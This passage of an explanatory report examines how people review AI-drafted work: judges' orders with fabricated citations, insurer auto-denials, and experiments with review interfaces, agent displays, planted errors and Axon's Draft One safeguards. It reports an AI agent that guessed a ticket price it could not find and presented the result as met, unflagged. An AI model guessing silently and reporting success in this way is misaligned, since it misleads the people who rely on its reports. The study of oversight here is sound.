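| Document | Opinion allowing a shareholder lawsuit to continue | Temporary restraining order, which restricts a party while a case proceeds |
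| Who used AI | A law school intern, with ChatGPT | A law clerk, with Perplexity |
| Issued | June 30, 2025 | July 20, 2025 |
| Withdrawn or replaced | July 23, 2025 | July 23, 2025 |

Neals (2025) wrote that the intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure, against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025) said his clerk had used Perplexity to draft from public information in the case file. Both judges said the errors occurred because somebody had published an early draft before it went through their chambers' normal review, which has several levels and includes citation-checking software. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight".

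Lawyers in the cases exposed the errors. The defendants' lawyers in Neals's case wrote to him on July 22. According to the ABA Journal, they listed three cited cases for which the opinion stated the opposite of the actual outcome, and many quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited. Grassley (2025) noted that the opinion also attributed to the defendants two statements they had not made. Earlier that month, lawyers in a separate case had complained of "pervasive and material inaccuracies" in the opinion, according to Boing Boing's *Smell of AI on judge's opinion with made-up citations* (2025).

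Wingate's order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't in the case, misquoted a statute, and referred to declarations by four people unconnected to the case, MeriTalk reports. When the defendants asked him to correct it, he replaced the order but at first refused to explain the errors and called them "clerical", according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025).

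Neither judge made clear in his letter whether he had read the draft before it appeared under his name. Either he read it and missed errors that the lawyers soon found, or the order went out without any check by the person accountable for it. The letters also don't explain how an unfinished draft came to be published.

Neals had told his staff not to use AI for research and drafting, but only verbally. Afterwards, he put the ban in writing and strengthened his review policy. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and has staff print every cited case and attach it to the final draft.

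These changes only partly address what went wrong. The intern had already broken two rules against using AI, so putting one of them in writing may not stop the next intern. Printed cases would help readers catch false quotations like those in Neals's opinion, but most of the errors reported in Wingate's order concerned the parties, the statute and the evidence. The second clerk might catch those. But both chambers already had a rule that staff should review every draft, and neither judge described a safeguard that would stop someone from publishing an unreviewed one.

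### A process built for volume and a process built for care

Publishing an unreviewed draft violated procedure in the judges' chambers, but if the former Cigna employees are right, the company's normal procedure was to sign denials without opening the file.

The remedies therefore differ. A judge's staff can follow the existing steps more reliably with little extra work. A conscientious medical director at Cigna could not have fixed PxDx alone, because there were too many claims. Spending one minute on each of the 300,000 denials would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 16 doctors working full time for the two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 78 doctors. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors, and that this would be inefficient.

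Outsiders can also discover a failure more easily in a court order than in an insurance denial. A court order is usually public, and each side's lawyers have a strong reason to read it closely. The defendants' lawyers took 22 days to report the errors in Neals's opinion, and Wingate replaced his order within three days. A Cigna denial goes to one patient, who may not know how the company reached its decision and has perhaps a few hundred dollars at stake. PxDx had been running for more than a decade when ProPublica reported on it.

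### What incidents can prove

Wingate's order referred to four people who had nothing to do with the case. That one incident is enough to disprove the general claim that a judge's name on an order guarantees a careful review.

As with lawyers' fake citations, though, known incidents don't give a failure rate. Their number depends on four things:

known incidents = drafts × p × m × d

The number of publicly reported errors doesn't reveal the reviewers' miss rate, because it also depends on how many drafts contain errors and what share of the missed errors somebody later finds and reports. Suppose court staff use AI to draft 1,000 orders, of which 100 contain an error. If reviewers miss two of the errors and lawyers find and report both, the public hears of two incidents. If reviewers miss all 100 and lawyers find and report only 2% of them, the public also hears of two, even though the miss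 rate is 100% instead of 2%.

For the federal courts, none of the four quantities is known. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, has an entry for the two orders, but nobody has counted the AI-assisted orders that were sound or the errors that no lawyer noticed. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it doesn't systematically track nationally how judges respond to suspected AI use in filings. Those filings come from lawyers and litigants, so errors in judges' own orders would have to be counted separately.

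Even a known incident can become hard to find in the public record. Both judges removed their faulty orders from the public docket, and Wingate refused the state attorney general's request to restore his. Copies remain in the case files because lawyers attached them to their own filings.

For Cigna, by contrast, there is a count of the denials that doctors signed but no count of how many were wrong. Successful appeals reveal some errors, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Across US insurers, customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to PBS.

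Appeals leave the error rate uncertain even when they are more common. ProPublica reported figures cited by the chair of a House committee that questioned Cigna in 2023. They covered Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the federal health programme mainly for older people. Members appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. (These refusals did not come from PxDx.) Appeals therefore overturned about 16% of all the refusals and upheld about 4%, and nobody appealed the other 80%. If every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 16% to 96%. The success rate of appeals can't narrow this range, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. An independent review of a random sample of the unappealed refusals could narrow it.

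## Interface changes meant to restore scrutiny

Review software can ask reviewers a question before they approve a draft, highlight the passages most likely to be wrong, or insert a fake error to test whether they notice. These changes address different failures, because some reviewers skim and need a reason to slow down, while others read every line but may still not know which one to doubt.

A change that helps reviewers catch more errors may also make them reject more good drafts or take much longer. A fair test therefore has to measure errors caught, good drafts rejected and time taken, but several published tests leave out at least one.

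### Questions before approval

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people reason before they can continue. Doctors use one when they have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on their first. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that Buçinca and colleagues tested such steps with AI advice in 2021. With these steps, people followed wrong suggestions less often than with an interface that only explained the suggestions, but they disliked the versions that worked best.

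Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on longer AI text. They recruited 214 people online to review five pieces of writing by GPT-4o, each with a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group picked a step in the plan and described the assumptions behind it. A second group named the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and an error counted as missed if the feedback didn't identify it.

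People who considered the AI's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who considered what might happen missed the most. No other difference in missed errors was significant, so neither question clearly beat clicking "Proceed". The control group raised the most false alarms, but the differences in false alarms could be due to chance. All four groups reported a similar mental load.

The paper also includes a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, and its result appears to be the opposite of the raw result. In the model, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumptions question than with no question. This may be a coding mistake, because the four groups rank in exactly the reverse of their raw order, and the tasks with errors come out as the easiest, although participants did worst on them. Both contradictions would disappear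 if the model had predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. The assumptions question would then have multiplied the odds of accurate feedback by about 2.2, which would be good evidence that it works.

Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, but those who answered it missed the most errors. A company that asked its staff which of the two to use would probably pick the worse one.

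Participants could also answer either question without finding the error, because they had to examine only one step and could pick a sound one. When the error was a missing step, the plan had no faulty step to pick.

Another way to make people think first is to hide the AI's answer until they have given their own. This barely helped the radiologists who received secretly altered advice. It is also a poor fit for long drafts, because answering first may require the reviewer to write much of the draft.

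### Highlighted errors and omissions

Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested whether highlights could direct reviewers to the right passages. Chakraborty (2024), Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, reports in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* that the participants were 140 of the firm's research staff. They had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles, using as much or as little of a supplied ChatGPT text as they liked.

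The highlights came in three colours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. Orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue marked things from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out, which were listed below the text. Purple marked terms that matched the prompt or a reference source and were therefore probably right.

| | No highlights | Orange and blue | All three colours |
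|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

People who saw highlights missed about 24% fewer errors in the first summary and about 9% fewer in the second.

The gain for omissions is much larger, and valuable because reviewers find omissions so hard to spot. But the blue list covered only items in the prompt, so a similar tool could remind a physician of a symptom that an AI's reply had ignored but would not suggest a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned.

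The purple highlights seem to have been a waste of time. People who had them took much longer than people who had only the other two colours, and caught no more omissions.

A real tool would probably do worse than this hypothetical one, because the researchers produced the highlights partly by hand, which presumably made the colours more accurate than software alone would manage. The article also gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often people deleted a true statement because it was orange.

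Highlights did not make participants feel more aware of the errors to look for, as all three groups gave similar answers when asked about this. According to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Renée Gosline, who led the MIT side, sees this as a sign of overconfidence. A simpler explanation is that the highlights pointed out errors without teaching people how to find them.

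### Errors left without a highlight

The researchers also planted errors that they deliberately left unmarked, but the article gives no separate result for them. This is the most important missing number, because a reader may take the absence of a highlight as a sign that the text is safe. The overall share of errors caught is

share caught = s × h + (1 − s) × u

where s is the share of errors that the tool highlights, h is the share of highlighted errors that the reviewer catches, and u is the share of unmarked errors that the reviewer catches.

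Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors without a tool. A tool then highlights half of the errors, and the reviewer catches 80% of those. If the reviewer still catches 40% of the unmarked errors, the overall share rises to 60%. If the reviewer stops reading the unmarked text, the share is 40%, the same as without the tool. If the tool highlights only 30% of the errors, a reviewer who reads only the highlighted text catches 24% of all errors, fewer than without the tool.

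The fall in u can be large. In the prescribing experiment, medical students caught fewer than half as many unsafe drugs when the system flagged a different drug as when they had no alerts.

The errors that a tool leaves unmarked may be the most convincing ones. One common method has a model answer the same question several times and highlights the claims that vary. *SpanUQ* (2026) points out that this method treats a false claim as certain if the model repeats it every time. The paper warns against any design that implies somebody has verified the unmarked text.

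*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested several ways of marking uncertainty in AI answers. It gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before they decided. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step in the reasoning, and a third saw shading on each uncertain word.

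| | No marks | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 17% | 23% | 18% | 11% |
| Correct overall | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

(A second set of estimates in the paper differs by up to five points but ranks the groups in the same order.)

None of the marks significantly improved accuracy or changed how long people took. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI significantly more often overall. They accepted more of its right answers and apparently more of its wrong ones, so the shading seems to have increased their trust in the AI without helping them tell when it was wrong.

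By contrast, people who saw scores for each step opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no marks, and they also searched the web less. They were about as accurate. The scores may have been a useful substitute for outside checking, or the links and searches may not have helped much.

Highlights that point to supporting evidence can make reviewers miss more errors. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to maths and reading problems, with up to two minutes for each. Some answers had highlights linking their claims to facts in the question, though a wrong answer can cite real facts and still draw a false conclusion from them. With highlights, students were faster and recognised 84% of the right answers, compared with 79% without. But they recognised a smaller share of the wrong answers, only 55%.

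Accenture's results may differ from these because its highlights indicated what to do. Orange marked a particular statement to consider removing, and blue showed what was missing. With a shaded word or a link to a fact, readers have to decide for themselves what to do.

### Displaying an agent's steps

An AI agent may visit dozens of web pages before it reports a result, so a reviewer checking the result has a long record to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of this problem with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

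In the first study, participants supervised the agent on everyday tasks. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants correctly judged 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist also took the longest, and each summary was used with different tasks, so these figures allow only a rough comparison. Participants who approved a wrong result often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can visit the right website and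 still read the wrong price.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. It linked each requirement and assumption to the matching part of the record. Each participant judged four results with the existing display and four with the new one, and half the results were wrong.

The researchers reported the differences as *Hedges' g*, which expresses a gap between two averages in standard deviations:

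g = (average with new display − average with old display) ÷ standard deviation × correction for small samples

When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second gap is 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.65 after the correction. The published figure, −0.65, is negative because the new display was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

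These labels describe the size of an effect, not how certain it is. The 95% confidence interval for the −0.65 runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. The −0.65 also covers only the cases in which people found the error. Over all cases, the new display saved 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

For accuracy, g was 0.18, a rise from 73% to 77%. The published averages also imply how many results of each kind participants got right, and these counts are less flattering:

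| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results rejected (false alarms) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Confidence when approving a right result (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when approving a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught exactly as many errors with either display. The whole gain in accuracy comes from two fewer false alarms.

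The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old display, people who approved a wrong result were noticeably less confident than people who approved a right one, and a manager could have used that difference to choose which approvals to recheck. With the new display, the difference disappeared because confidence in wrong approvals rose by 1.2 points (g = 0.85). The confidence interval for this effect is wide, from 0.01 to 1.88.

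Green check marks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so reviewers who relied on it saw green check marks even for requirements the agent had wrongly counted as met.

The experiment may underestimate what a better display could do. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would help them equally with either display. Few people would take that much trouble at work, as some of the participants admitted.

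### An "Early Draft" label

A reviewer may also relax because a draft looks finished. Atlassian, which sells software for managing work, tested this on 903 office workers, who reviewed a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two basic flaws. It included no plan for getting employees to use the new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of requests.

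In Atlassian's study, some participants saw a rough version and others saw one that AI had polished. Those who saw the polished version were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw, 15% less likely to flag the second, and 18% less willing to give feedback. Atlassian doesn't give the underlying detection rates, so the 22% could mean a fall from 90% to 70% or from 9% to 7%.

Reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished version, so they didn't miss the flaws by rushing. They read it 31% more slowly, which implies it was also longer. Decoding business jargon probably takes effort that doesn't help reviewers notice a missing plan.

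A third group saw the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. Atlassian reports that this almost entirely removed the effect of the polish. The share of reviewers who considered the proposal highly finished fell from 37% to 21%, and their willingness to criticise returned to the level for the rough version. But Atlassian doesn't publish how often this group found the two flaws that matter. People who feel free to criticise may raise more objections without finding them, and the test didn't measure false alarms. The label and the request also came together, so either could have made the difference.

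The label would be easy to try, but it suits a colleague's proposal better than routine AI output. If every AI reply to a patient carried the words "Early Draft", physicians would probably stop noticing them within a week. Atlassian's fix may also appeal to a software company because it lets people keep using AI to polish their drafts. Atlassian's own results suggest that sending the rough version would be an even simpler remedy.

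### Planting errors in live work

Airports have a more direct way to keep screeners alert, called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This lets the airport measure detection rates during ordinary shifts. It also makes weapons appear more often, which could reduce the tendency to miss rare targets.

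An employer could do the same with AI drafts. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies periodically insert errors into AI output, track whether reviewers catch them, and share the results anonymously with the team. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, since high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. These suggestions are advice, not test results.

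The main difficulty is that a reliable estimate needs many planted errors. Suppose a company plants 40 errors among one reviewer's drafts and the reviewer catches 26, or 65%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%. If the reviewer catches 30 of the next 40, the apparent improvement to 75% could easily be luck. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 350 planted errors, or 7,000 drafts if the company plants an error in 5% of them. A company can reach this number sooner by pooling its reviewers, but the estimate then applies to the department, not to any one reviewer.

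Planted errors can also help estimate how many of the AI's own errors got through. Suppose the same reviewer caught 13 of the AI's errors during the period. If the AI's errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 13 ÷ 0.65 = 20, and the reviewer missed seven. If they are half as likely to be caught, there were about 40, and the reviewer missed 27. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the AI's own.

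Planted errors can cause harm if reviewers miss them, and the reviewer in this example missed 14. When a baggage screener misses a planted picture of a gun, nobody is harmed, because there is no gun in the bag, but a planted change to a dose could reach a patient. The software therefore has to record every planted error and remove any that remain after the reviewer approves the draft but before anyone uses it. This is harder if reviewers can copy the text into another program.

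Planted errors also take up reviewers' time. If the AI makes an error in 1% of drafts and the company plants one in another 5%, five out of six errors a reviewer finds will be planted. The software should reveal a planted error as soon as the reviewer flags it, so nobody wastes time correcting it.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors, especially if their pay depends on catching them, and still miss as many natural errors as before. The company could detect this by having someone else audit a random sample of approved drafts. If reviewers catch more planted errors but the audits find no fewer natural ones, they have probably learned to recognise the planted ones. Varying the planted errors would help, particularly by deleting information as well as altering it.

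### Absurd sentences in police reports

Draft One, a product of the police technology company Axon, uses AI to write police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. An officer has to review the draft before submitting it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) confirms that the software has several features meant to make officers read:

- Blanks marked "INSERT" appear where the audio lacked some necessary information. An officer can't submit the report until they are gone.
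- An optional setting adds obvious errors to the draft, and the officer has to remove them before copying or submitting it. One example is a sentence about a spy network of highly trained squirrels.
- Another optional setting requires or recommends that officers change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words.
- The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

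In a white paper, the American Civil Liberties Union describes the blanks and the silly sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene, as "purported safeguards" (ACLU, 2024). The scepticism is reasonable, because Axon's guide gives no evidence of how many real errors officers catch with or without these features.

Noticing a squirrel doesn't show that an officer would notice a believable mistake. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, gives a good example of such a mistake in its investigation of Draft One. People often say "yeah" just to show they are listening, and EFF asks whether the AI might record this as agreement or even a confession. An officer can spot the squirrel by skimming, but to catch the misrecorded "yeah" they have to remember the conversation or play the recording.

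Experiments with other kinds of work support this distinction. Programmers working with a coding agent and people checking emissions figures both caught obvious errors far more often than subtle ones.

An absurd sentence is better at exposing officers who don't read at all, but Draft One makes poor use of it even for this purpose. The software blocks a report until the officer removes every absurd sentence, so a police chief would learn nothing from a 100% removal rate. Failed attempts would be more informative, because an officer who tries to submit a report with an absurd sentence still in it evidently hasn't read it. But the audit records that the guide describes cover only draft requests, signatures and changes to settings, not failed attempts.

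The absurd sentences appear only after the officer inserts the draft into the report, not in the preview. An officer who has read the preview carefully must therefore read the text again, and may look only for nonsense this time.

The minimum-change setting has a different weakness. Moving words counts as a change, so an officer can satisfy the rule by swapping two paragraphs. Filling in the blanks also counts, though removing the planted absurdities sensibly doesn't. An officer could meet a 10% minimum on a 400-word draft by adding 40 words to the blanks, without checking anything the AI wrote.

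Safeguards can also fail for technical reasons. According to EFF, Axon told a Colorado police department that a bug had let officers bypass them on at least three occasions.

When EFF published its investigation in July 2025, nobody outside Axon could easily check how much officers edited, because Draft One didn't keep the original drafts. An Axon product manager said this was deliberate, to avoid "disclosure headaches" for customers. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes an analysis in which the company itself would compare drafts with submitted reports to improve the software. Axon has since responded to new laws by announcing, in its user guide, an option for police departments to keep the original drafts. The option is off by default.

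Keeping the drafts would show what officers changed, but not what they missed. A police department could test whether the absurd sentences work by turning them on for a random half of its reports. Independent reviewers could then compare all the reports with the body-camera recordings and count the AI's remaining mistakes. This would test the safeguard on real errors without adding believable false statements to evidence that might send someone to prison.
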